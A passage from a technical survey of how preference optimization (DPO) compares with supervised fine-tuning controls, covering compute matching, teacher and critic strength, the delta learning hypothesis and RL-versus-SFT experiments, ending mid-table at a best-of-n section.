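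It also leaves out the prompt. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, point out that the usual DPO code processes the prompt twice, once with each answer. SFT processes it once, so the ratio stays at 2.7 however long the prompt is. Wang and Hegde removed the repetition by putting the prompt and both answers into one sequence and blocking the rejected answer from attending to the chosen one. If the prompt is $r$ times as long as an answer, DPO then costs

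$$\frac{8N(r+2)T}{6N(r+1)T} = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{r+2}{r+1}$$

times as much as SFT. At the median $r$ of 0.42 in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of chat preferences, the ratio falls to 2.3. For summaries of Reddit posts, where the median is 11.1, it falls to 1.4. Actual savings can be smaller. With short sequences packed together, Wang and Hegde measured a speed-up of 1.17 on UltraFeedback, about the ideal, but only 1.35 on the Reddit data, where the formula predicts 1.85.

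Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, measured the compute that DPO and SFT used on a set of synthetic tutoring conversations. DPO used 3.6 to 3.7 times as much as SFT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and about twice as much on two small GPT-2 models. These ratios are not a direct test of the estimate, because SFT trained on whole conversations (26,621 in the full set) and DPO trained on pairs cut from them (65,606). The DPO runs also used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. LoRA reduces the compute for each training token by about a third but doesn't reduce the compute for the reference model, so if both methods use it, the expected ratio for one pair is 3.

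Many recipes also generate their own pairs. Sampling eight candidates takes about $2NT$ FLOPs each, and scoring them with a model of equal size takes another $2NT$ each. This adds $32NT$ and brings the total for a DPO pair to $48NT$, equal to eight epochs of SFT. A larger scorer requires more compute. Pan, Shen and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt from a 3-billion-parameter model and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which takes over $40NT$ before any training. In practice, sampling takes longer than its share of FLOPs suggests, because the model generates one token at a time and spends much of that time reading memory.

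SFT on the chosen answers needs the same sampling and scoring as DPO, because that is how the chosen answers are identified. The $32NT$ therefore counts toward both runs, and a fair comparison still gives SFT 2.7 epochs. Eight epochs would be fair for SFT on answers that already exist, such as human-written ones.

### Preferred-FT in the first DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues included an SFT control, Preferred-FT, in 2023. They started with a GPT-J model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts (the "SFT model"). They trained it further on human preference data, once with DPO and once with SFT on the preferred summaries. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, while Preferred-FT "does not improve significantly over the SFT model".

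The source of the summaries may explain much of this. They came from a model trained in much the same way as the starting checkpoint, so a chosen summary was roughly the better of two that the checkpoint could have written itself. By the best-of-n formula, the better of two samples beats a new one at most two thirds of the time, even with perfect labelling, and a model that imitated the chosen summaries perfectly would have gained no more than that. DPO can do better than the answers it trains on. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value in this test, its theoretical optimum squares the ratio of how often an answer is chosen to how often it is rejected.

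Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for the dialogue test, so they trained Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model, on the chosen answers. They used the resulting model, Preferred-FT, as both a baseline and the starting point for DPO. DPO's lead over Preferred-FT therefore includes the effect of an extra stage of training. A matched control would have continued the SFT for as long as the DPO stage lasted.

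### SFT that equals or beats DPO

When the chosen answers are better than what the starting checkpoint usually writes, SFT does much better. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to handle harmful prompts in six languages without becoming less useful on ordinary ones. Two larger models answered each harmful prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. For ordinary prompts, GPT-4 chose between a machine-translated answer and a new one from Command R+, the larger of those two models. Harmful prompts made up 15% of the training data in the main runs.

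| Model | Harmful answers, judged by GPT-4 | Harmful answers, judged by people | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8% | 56.7% | – |
| SFT on preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO from the base model | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| SFT on preferred answers, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

In this experiment, SFT and DPO started from the same checkpoint and used the same pairs, and SFT scored higher on both safety and general quality. At equal epochs, SFT would also have used less compute. DPO may have done worse because the base model was unlikely to write either answer in a pair. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen answers before DPO when the pairs come from another model.

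Adding DPO after SFT raised the win rate by 3.6 points but also produced more harmful answers, according to both GPT-4 and the human judges. The study did not include a second round of SFT for comparison, so the 3.6 points could come from the preferences or the extra training.

Pan and colleagues ran a closer comparison to test their theorem that online DPO with fixed chosen answers is approximately SFT. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they gathered five answers from several models and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. In one run, they did SFT on the top-ranked answer. In the online DPO run, they used that same answer as the chosen answer and a new sample from the model being trained as the rejected answer. They also ran ordinary DPO with different choices of rejected answer.

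| Run on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answer | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best against second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

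The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the win rate against a fixed reference model, corrected for length. The other columns give scores on tests of general knowledge, following checkable instructions, avoiding common misconceptions, and school mathematics. All scores are averages over three seeds.

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT gained 23.1 points and online DPO gained 24.9. The two were also close on Open Assistant 2, a smaller set of 4,603 prompts, where SFT reached 18.7 and online DPO 19.0. Online DPO also has to generate a rejected answer for each pair, which raises its compute to $18NT$, three times that of SFT. Pan and colleagues do not give the number of SFT epochs. If SFT ran for two epochs, as DPO did, it came this close with a third of the compute.

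The tie is less clear for ordinary DPO, which most developers use. When the rejected answer was the worst one, DPO beat SFT by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by 3.2 on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. When the rejected answer was the second-best one, DPO fell behind SFT on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K and kept only part of its lead on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. Rejected answers seem to help in ways that a chat benchmark doesn't measure, at least when they are bad enough.

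### What SFT on the chosen answers leaves in

SFT on the chosen answers still uses the preference labels to select its training data, but it omits the contrast with worse answers. The labels may therefore have helped even if SFT and DPO tie, and a researcher who credits them only with DPO's lead over SFT can understate their value.

Aakanksha and colleagues included a control that repairs this. Their SFT-Random run fine-tuned on one answer picked at random from each pair. The prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the number of examples were the same as for SFT on the preferred answers, which they called SFT-Preferred. With both runs, DPO's lead over random picking splits into two parts:

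$$S_{\text{DPO}} - S_{\text{random}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}})}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{DPO}} - S_{\text{chosen}})}_{\text{contrast, loss and extra compute}}$$

Here $S$ is the score of each run. The first bracket is the cleaner comparison because both SFT runs use the same loss and number of steps. Only their token counts may differ, if the preferred answers tend to be longer.

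SFT-Preferred beat SFT-Random's safety score by 7.4% when harmful prompts made up 15% of the data, and by 12.2% when they made up all of it. The labels clearly helped, but most of the improvement may not have needed them. In the table's GPT-4 judgements, SFT-Preferred cut harmful answers from 30.8% to 11.2%, a drop of 19.6 points. Random picking would account for about 12 of those points if the 7.4% means percentage points, and nearly 19 if it means a relative difference. The comparison is rough because the 7.4% comes from a different set of test prompts.

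The selection effect may come from avoiding machine-translated text. For ordinary prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Command R+ answer to the translated one 56% of the time overall and about 70% in most languages, so preferred answers included less machine-translated text than random ones. Using Command R+ answers throughout might have had the same effect without any labels.

The value of selection depends on how much the candidates differ. If both answers are samples from the starting checkpoint, SFT on randomly picked ones should on average produce no gain at first. SFT on the chosen answers is then a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and nearly all of its gain comes from selection. If a strong teacher wrote both answers, SFT on randomly picked ones already provides most of the gain available from imitation.

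Pan and colleagues did not run SFT on random answers, but their DPO runs suggest that selecting good answers mattered a great deal. They always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 25.8 with the second-worst answer as chosen, 26.7 with the middle one, 30.9 with the second best and 36.5 with the best. An answer picked at random from the five would have an average reward-model score of −4.35, close to the middle answer's −4.18. If SFT responds to answer quality as DPO does, SFT on random answers would score about ten points lower than SFT on the best ones. Selection by the reward model would then account for about ten points of SFT's 23-point gain, even though SFT and DPO scored almost the same.

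When the pairs come from a larger pool, a random-answer control better measures what the scorer added if it draws from all the candidates instead of only the pair. If a developer keeps only the best and worst of five answers, choosing randomly between them gives the best answer half the time, while drawing from all five gives it a fifth of the time. The averages may be close (−4.74 against −4.35 in Pan and colleagues' data), but choosing from the pair mixes very good and very bad examples.

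### How much the rejected answers add

Comparing DPO runs that use the same chosen answers but different rejected ones shows how much the choice of rejected answer matters, which SFT cannot show. When Pan and colleagues kept the best UltraFeedback answer as chosen and varied the rejected one, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 33.6 to 36.5, a spread of 2.9 points. The spread was 10.7 points when they varied the chosen answer.

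They also built sets of pairs with the same chosen answers but a wider or narrower gap in reward-model score between the chosen and rejected answers. The wider gap raised results by 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. In another comparison, a wider gap seemed to raise results by up to 4.6 points, but the chosen answers in the wide-gap set were also slightly better.

One of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They replaced a tenth of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included the starting checkpoint's own samples, and report that the chosen answers stayed the same. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. The 4.9-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than any they got by making rejected answers better or worse, and the new score is 3.6 points above that of their SFT run on the same chosen answers. Whether the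 model would have written a rejected answer may matter more than how bad the answer is, because an answer the model would never write gives DPO little to correct.

### When the SFT baseline is the starting checkpoint

Feng and Pilanci's results seem to contradict the near-tie. They compared SFT, DPO and their own method, which trains a small network on top of a frozen model. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO beat SFT in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 11 to 30 points. For Llama-3.1-8B on the tutoring data, SFT scored 10.9 and DPO 40.7. In a blind survey, 107 people chose among the outputs of four methods. On the tutoring data, DPO received 28.8% of the votes and SFT 16.6%.

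But the SFT model in these comparisons appears to be the checkpoint DPO started from, after one epoch of SFT. If so, the gap measures the effect of everything the second stage added, including the extra training steps. It shows that the stage helped, but not that SFT with the same data and compute would have done worse.

Feng and Pilanci built the tutoring pairs without a judge. They labeled the tutor's immediate reply to the student as chosen and the tutor's next reply, which answered a later question, as rejected. DPO could therefore learn to answer the question at hand. One SFT output that they print, about what glucose does in the body, continues into the student's next question. If many SFT answers did this, part of the gap could come from a failure to stop, which further SFT on single replies might have fixed.

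The results were less one-sided on MT-Bench, their other automatic benchmark for these models, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. SFT beat DPO in four of the same nine combinations, tied in two and lost in three. With the tutoring data, Mistral-7B scored 8.1 after SFT and 6.1 after DPO, although DPO had won by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2. Each score rests on only 20 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, whether a matched SFT run would have had much of a gap to close depends on the benchmark.

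### More DPO as the control

Extra compute can also confound a comparison between two kinds of preference training. Pre-DPO first trains a model with DPO or a related loss called SimPO. It then returns to the starting checkpoint and runs DPO with the trained model in place of the usual reference model. This gives more weight to pairs whose labels the first run learned well. Because the method requires two training runs, a higher score could come from doing twice the training.

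Pan, Shen and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, using a control that ran ordinary DPO for two epochs. The base version had been through SFT on a public chat dataset, and the instruct version had already been tuned by its developer. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 6.1 | 19.0 |
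| DPO, 1 epoch | 10.5 | 36.3 |
| DPO, 2 epochs | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Pre-DPO | 12.5 | 39.3 |

The second epoch of DPO raised the base version's score by half a point and lowered the instruct version's by 1.1 points. Extra training therefore explains little of Pre-DPO's advantage over a single epoch. Pre-DPO still beats the two-epoch control by 1.5 points for the base version and 4.1 for the instruct version. Pan, Shen and colleagues don't report how much these results vary across seeds, so the 1.5-point margin could be noise. Their list of best settings also has no separate entry for the two-epoch run. If they reused the settings tuned for one epoch, the second epoch might have helped more with a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$.

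This control does not test whether the labels caused the first gain, from 6.1 to 10.5 or from 19.0 to 36.3. For each version of the model, every preference run used the same labels, and none of the controls was SFT on the chosen answers. The results do suggest that the second half of a compute budget can add much less than the first. The extra training in an SFT run with 2.7 times as many epochs may also add little, so equal compute may help SFT less than expected.

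### Undertuned and overtrained SFT

An SFT control exaggerates DPO's lead if the model was trained too little or with poor settings. It also exaggerates the lead if training repeated the same answers until the model memorized them, even if the compute was equal.

An SFT control can easily use the wrong learning rate. Feng and Pilanci note that DPO normally uses a rate about ten times smaller than SFT does, so a control that copies DPO's rate may barely change the model. Pan and colleagues gave SFT twice the peak rate of DPO, $10^{-6}$ against $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and report no search over other values. Their SFT run may therefore have been undertuned, which would strengthen their conclusion because SFT nearly equalled online DPO anyway. The same flaw would undermine the result of a study where DPO wins.

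The number of hyperparameter settings tried for each method also matters. In the sentiment experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, every method except Preferred-FT had its own setting for how far the model could move from the reference, and they varied it across runs. The Preferred-FT runs differed only in their random seed. They evaluated every run every 100 steps, which shows how Preferred-FT changes with training time, but they could also have varied its learning rate or added a KL penalty. They did little tuning of DPO in their larger experiments either, so this objection applies mainly to the sentiment results.

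A long search over settings can produce a lead by chance, just as picking the best of several seeds can. If run scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 15 runs averages 1.7 points above their true mean, while a single SFT run has no such advantage. Equal search budgets would remove this advantage, as would choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another.

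Overtraining is harder to recognize. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the best answers in Open Assistant 2 lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 71.5 and the MMLU score from 62.1 to 60.4. On UltraFeedback, which had nine times as many prompts, the scores fell by 0.2 and 0.5 points. The larger drop on Open Assistant 2 could come from repeating a small dataset, or from the answers themselves, since its best answers had lower reward-model scores. Online DPO lowered scores on both benchmarks by about as much, so the drop was not specific to SFT.

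A researcher can answer much of this objection by reporting SFT after one, two and 2.7 epochs, which match one epoch of DPO in steps, tokens and compute respectively. If DPO beats all three, the choice of match does not explain its lead. If SFT peaks after one epoch and then declines, the compute-matched run is the wrong baseline to report. The three results should come from separate runs, because most recipes lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of training. A checkpoint from partway through a longer run is saved while the learning rate is still high, so it can score worse than a run planned to end there.

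## Experiments that hold the teacher and the gold data fixed

Even with matched data and compute, a comparison is unfair if the preference run has a better source of knowledge. A developer may do SFT on answers from an older, cheaper model and then collect preference labels from a newer, stronger one. Or people may write the SFT answers in a hurry and later compare answers more carefully. In both cases, the preference-trained model benefits from knowledge or human work that the SFT model never received. To remove this advantage, researchers have to give the better source to both runs or withhold it from both.

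### A weak teacher and a strong critic

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) used the better teacher for both runs. At the time, popular open SFT datasets contained answers from GPT-3.5, while preference labels often came from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude write new answers to them.

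The preference pipeline first did SFT on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, a share chosen because Llama 7B barely improved when SFT also included the other 90%. For the rest, a critic compared the teacher's answer with a sample from the SFT model, and DPO trained on the critic's labels. The SFT-only runs used all the prompts. A judge then compared each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

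| Run | SFT answers | Preference labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak SFT | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| Weak SFT, then DPO | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Over 10 points higher, except for Llama 7B |
| Strong SFT | GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as weak SFT with DPO, or better |
| Strong SFT, then DPO | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than strong SFT |

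The third row shows that a developer with access to GPT-4 could do at least as well by asking it for answers instead of labels, although the first two rows alone suggest a large gain from preference optimization. The results followed the same pattern when Claude provided the answers and the labels.

The labels still have some value. Each carries at most one bit, so GPT-4's about 41,000 labels amount to roughly 5 kilobytes, while the strong SFT run received 46,000 full answers. The last two rows compare the training methods more closely, because both runs trained on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, either as SFT examples or as one side of a pair. Their near-tie fits Pan and colleagues' theorem that DPO against a model's own samples starts out much like SFT.

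The critic and the judge were always the same model, with the same prompt template. Sharma and colleagues point out that one would therefore expect DPO to win, since it trains on the same preferences that decide the score. But in the strong SFT run, GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, and a judge may favour answers in its own style. Using a judge from another company could have tested this. Tuning also favoured SFT, because the researchers tried three learning rates for it and kept the best checkpoint, but used a single learning rate and a single $\beta$ for all DPO runs.

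Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other models. Swapping pairs between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B tested whether Llama's pairs were the cause. Llama scored 45.0 after training on its own pairs and 47.6 after training on Mistral's, while Mistral scored 71.1 with its own and 68.5 with Llama's. Changing the pairs moved the score by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while changing the base model moved it by 23.5. A gain measured on one base model may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on another.

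The researchers illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem of 100 actions ranked by reward. A teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and a student's on the 40th. SFT on 500,000 of the teacher's actions earned more reward than preference training on 500,000 perfectly labelled pairs of the student's actions, because those pairs contained almost no good actions to reinforce. The same shortage may explain why strong SFT could beat weak SFT with DPO when GPT-3.5 wrote the best available answers. It does not explain the last row of the table, where the pairs included GPT-4's answers.

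Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback, where other studies have documented gains over SFT. People who write thousands of answers may lack the time, incentive or knowledge to write good ones but can still recognize a good answer, so the same person can be a weak teacher and a strong critic. People also compare two answers faster than they write one, while a language model may need more computation to compare two long answers than to write its own.

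### Gains without a stronger source

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025) withheld the strong teacher from both runs. They proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even if it could write better answers itself. In their first test, they removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained two Llama models on what remained and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks.

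| Training | Llama 3B, average | Llama 8B, average | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3 |

For the 8B model, DPO scored 8.4 points above SFT but only 0.6 points above the starting checkpoint, because SFT had lowered the model's score by 7.8 points. When the chosen answers are worse than the model's own, SFT on them is too weak a baseline, and the starting checkpoint is the right comparison. This test also still relied on a strong critic, because UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

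In the second test, Geng and colleagues removed the critic. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, without anyone reading the answers. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the preference order reversed lowered it to 63.2.

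The reversed-label split gives these estimates of the label effect and the label-free effect:

| Benchmark | Start | Own answers preferred | Smaller model's answers preferred | Label effect | Label-free effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 63.9 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| IFEval | 78.2 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 72.7 | 71.4 | 72.1 | −0.35 | −0.95 |

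On average, the labels account for the whole gain, and the rest of the run lowered scores slightly. But the gain is small, and half of it comes from a 1.8-point rise on IFEval, or about ten of its 541 prompts. More than half of that rise appears to be independent of the labels. The better evidence is that the labels helped on seven of the eight benchmarks, all but BIG-Bench Hard, a test of general reasoning.

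### Three headings over two

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
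| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 3 | 6.1 |

No answer in the DPO data had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The last row is the control for extra training. Both answers in each of its pairs had three headings, so the labels did not favor any number of headings, and the number in the model's answers hardly changed.

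The reversed-label split fails here. It gives a label effect of 40 and a label-free effect of 35.2, so it predicts about 41 headings for the last row, where the actual count is 6.1. The count can't fall below zero, so the reversed run could lower it only slightly. The experiment also shows that DPO can push a trait far past anything in its data, which helps only if more of the trait is better.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the delta effect for a simple linear classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the direction of the perfect classifier and $\theta_0$ that of the student. Two teachers, with directions $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label random inputs, and the student learns to prefer the first teacher's labels. With all directions scaled to length one, the average update moves the student along

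$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

If the first teacher is more accurate, $v$ points partly towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions, these are almost always nearly perpendicular to the student's errors, so they do little harm at first. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the proof guarantees an improvement for at least 90% of teacher pairs once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

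The theorem shows that two weak teachers can help, but not that they can produce a large gain. If the errors are exactly perpendicular and the updates follow their average, the student in this example improves only slightly, peaking at 80.2%. With further training, $v$ gradually replaces the student's original direction and accuracy falls towards 57%.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues got a large gain when they rebuilt the preference data of Tülu 3. The original recipe collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. The new version kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

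They also tested the critic separately by having GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. Its labels matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9. For these pairs, using a strong critic did not improve the average.

It is less clear whether the experiment also removed the strong teacher. Qwen 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting checkpoint, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 while the checkpoint scored 31.2. It could therefore still have been a much stronger teacher in math. The next table groups the benchmarks by whether the model that wrote the chosen answers outscored the starting checkpoint on them.

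| Pairs | Overall gain | Mean gain where the chosen model was stronger | Mean gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 6.2 | 8.1 (7 benchmarks) | 2.6 (4 benchmarks) |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 3.9 | 8.4 (4 benchmarks) | 1.3 (7 benchmarks) |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 2.1 | 8.7 (1 benchmark) | 1.4 (10 benchmarks) |

In all three cases, the gains were much larger on benchmarks where the starting checkpoint could learn from the chosen model. But the checkpoint was also weak on those benchmarks, so any good training might have helped most there. Results with the original Tülu 3 data support this reading, since that data raised scores on the first row's two groups of benchmarks by 7.5 and 2.8 points, almost the same split. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better teacher.

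Some results are hard to explain by imitation of the teacher. Training on the Llama pairs raised the model's score on GSM8K (school mathematics) from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3B scored 75.7. SFT on the same Llama answers lowered the score. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on Qwen pairs scored 36.1, about twice Qwen 3B's 17.8. On MATH, that model scored 42.6, well below Qwen 3B, so imitation remains a plausible cause there.

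### One annotation budget for both stages

A developer who has not yet collected any data can ask how to divide a budget for a fixed number of examples between SFT answers and preference pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They gave SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget and spent the rest on pairs for DPO. The run with 100% SFT is the control for extra annotation.

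With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, a larger share of preference pairs usually helped. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Skipping SFT worked badly. The pretrained model often answered mathematics problems with a single number or phrase, and training on 10,000 preference pairs did not teach it the required step-by-step format. Moving 1,000 of those 10,000 examples to SFT fixed this and improved GSM8K results by 15–20%. Because some SFT helps so much at the start, comparing pure SFT with pure DPO from a pretrained model does little to show what DPO adds after SFT.

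For the mathematics task, GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers and scored a Llama model's answers to make the preference data. Both methods therefore used the same teacher, but for different tasks, much as in Sharma and colleagues' work. The Llama model had already trained on 1,000 of GPT-4o's answers, which the budget for preference data does not include. At a budget of 1,000 pairs, there are as many uncounted answers as pairs.

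The result also depends on prices. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $23 per 10,000 SFT answers from GPT-4o and $11 per 10,000 preference labels, so the same budget buys about twice as many preference pairs as SFT answers. They leave computation out of the budget because an hour of training, enough for 10,000 examples, cost about $1.75. That is negligible compared with the cost of human annotation, but it is about 16% of the price of GPT-4o's preference labels.

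### Gold solutions or gold final answers

For mathematics, the outside knowledge can be gold data, either full worked solutions for SFT or only the final answers for reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the same problems. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained each with GRPO, SFT or both. GRPO rewarded correct final answers and gave a small bonus for format. One SFT run used a single solution per problem, and another used all of them, about 23 per problem.

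On GSM8K, GRPO raised the accuracy of a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. For checkpoints trained on 10 billion tokens or more, GRPO alone beat SFT with one solution per problem and matched SFT followed by GRPO, even though it used no worked solutions. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model without giving it better examples to imitate.

With 23 solutions per problem, SFT roughly equalled GRPO on a single attempt and beat it on pass@8 and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 8 or 32 sampled answers is correct. Part of GRPO's lead over the ordinary SFT run may therefore have come from training on more varied answers. Over ten passes through the data, GRPO sampled 320 attempts at each problem, while the ordinary SFT run reused one solution.

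On the harder MATH problems, GRPO did worse than SFT, even when SFT used only one solution per problem. GRPO matched SFT only after Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematical text, including worked solutions to similar problems, to pretraining. A run that appears to need no worked solutions may depend on ones in the model's pretraining data.

The researchers trained every run until it stopped improving instead of matching compute. GRPO took several days and SFT a few hours. More passes over the same solutions would not have helped SFT, but the comparison does not show how well SFT would have done with the same compute spent on producing new solutions. GRPO also failed with some random seeds on the earliest checkpoints. The reported scores come from seeds that worked, so the jump from 2% to 18% is a favourable case.

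*Decomposing the Delta* tests how much gold final answers matter in DPO. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model was trained separately on each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected solutions. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1 to 73.0 when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect. It reached at least 71.9 with every other combination, even when incorrect solutions were preferred to correct ones. By the reversed-label split, correctness contributed at most 0.55 points and the rest of the run at least 1.35, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which solution was correct.

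### Whether the two main results conflict

Sharma and colleagues show that a stronger source can explain a gain from preference training, while Geng and colleagues show that a gain can occur without a stronger source. Both can be true, because different gains can have different causes. But similar controls in the two studies gave opposite results. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the stronger source's answers equalled or beat DPO. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, DPO with chosen answers from Qwen 3B beat SFT on answers from Qwen 72B.

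The starting checkpoints probably explain much of this. Sharma and colleagues began with pretrained models, and their DPO runs followed SFT on only about 4,600 answers, so the models could still learn a great deal from a strong teacher. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on about a million examples, including human-written answers and answers from GPT-4o, so it had less to gain from further imitation, as Geng and colleagues note.

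*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same pattern with a strong teacher. Continued SFT on a large Qwen model's answers lowered scores on every benchmark in the comparison. DPO that preferred the same answers to those of a much smaller Qwen model produced strong gains in mathematics and code. Both runs used the same teacher, so access to it can't explain the difference. The rejected answers gave DPO information that SFT lacked, by showing the model what to avoid.

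Results for reasoning models are mixed. In *Decomposing the Delta*, SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved the starting checkpoint, while SFT on solutions from the much weaker s1-7B made it worse. DPO produced similar gains with either model's solutions. The DeepSeek-R1 pairs contrasted correct solutions with incorrect ones, while the s1-7B pairs simply used its solutions as the preferred responses and those of the smaller s1-3B as the rejected ones.

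In the cleanest experiment without a stronger source, Llama 8B learned to prefer its own answers and gained 0.4 points. Geng and colleagues' 6.2-point gain came from pairs whose chosen answers were often better than the starting checkpoint's in the subjects that improved. Sharma and colleagues' gains of over 10 points are increases in win rate on a single chat benchmark, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, none of these experiments shows a gain of that size from preferences alone, with every stronger source removed.

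Studies also disagree about how much the quality of the chosen answers matters. Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint and found that improving the chosen answers raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers stayed about the same. Geng and colleagues compared 21 sets of pairs from Qwen models and found that the gap mattered more. Gains grew as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once the model that wrote them was about as good as the one being trained.

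That threshold may reconcile the two findings if many of Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen answers fell below the checkpoint's own level. Scoring the checkpoint's answers to the training prompts on the same scale as the chosen answers would test this directly, but neither study did so. The benchmarks also differ, since Pan and colleagues' figures are for chat alone, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning or code.

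## Comparisons with best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

A reward model or answer checker is also a source of outside knowledge, and a developer can use it without any preference training. Best-of-n sampling uses it only to choose among answers, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses it to choose answers for SFT. As controls, both keep the reward model or checker but remove part of the training.

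| Method | Changes the weights | Trains on failed answers | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
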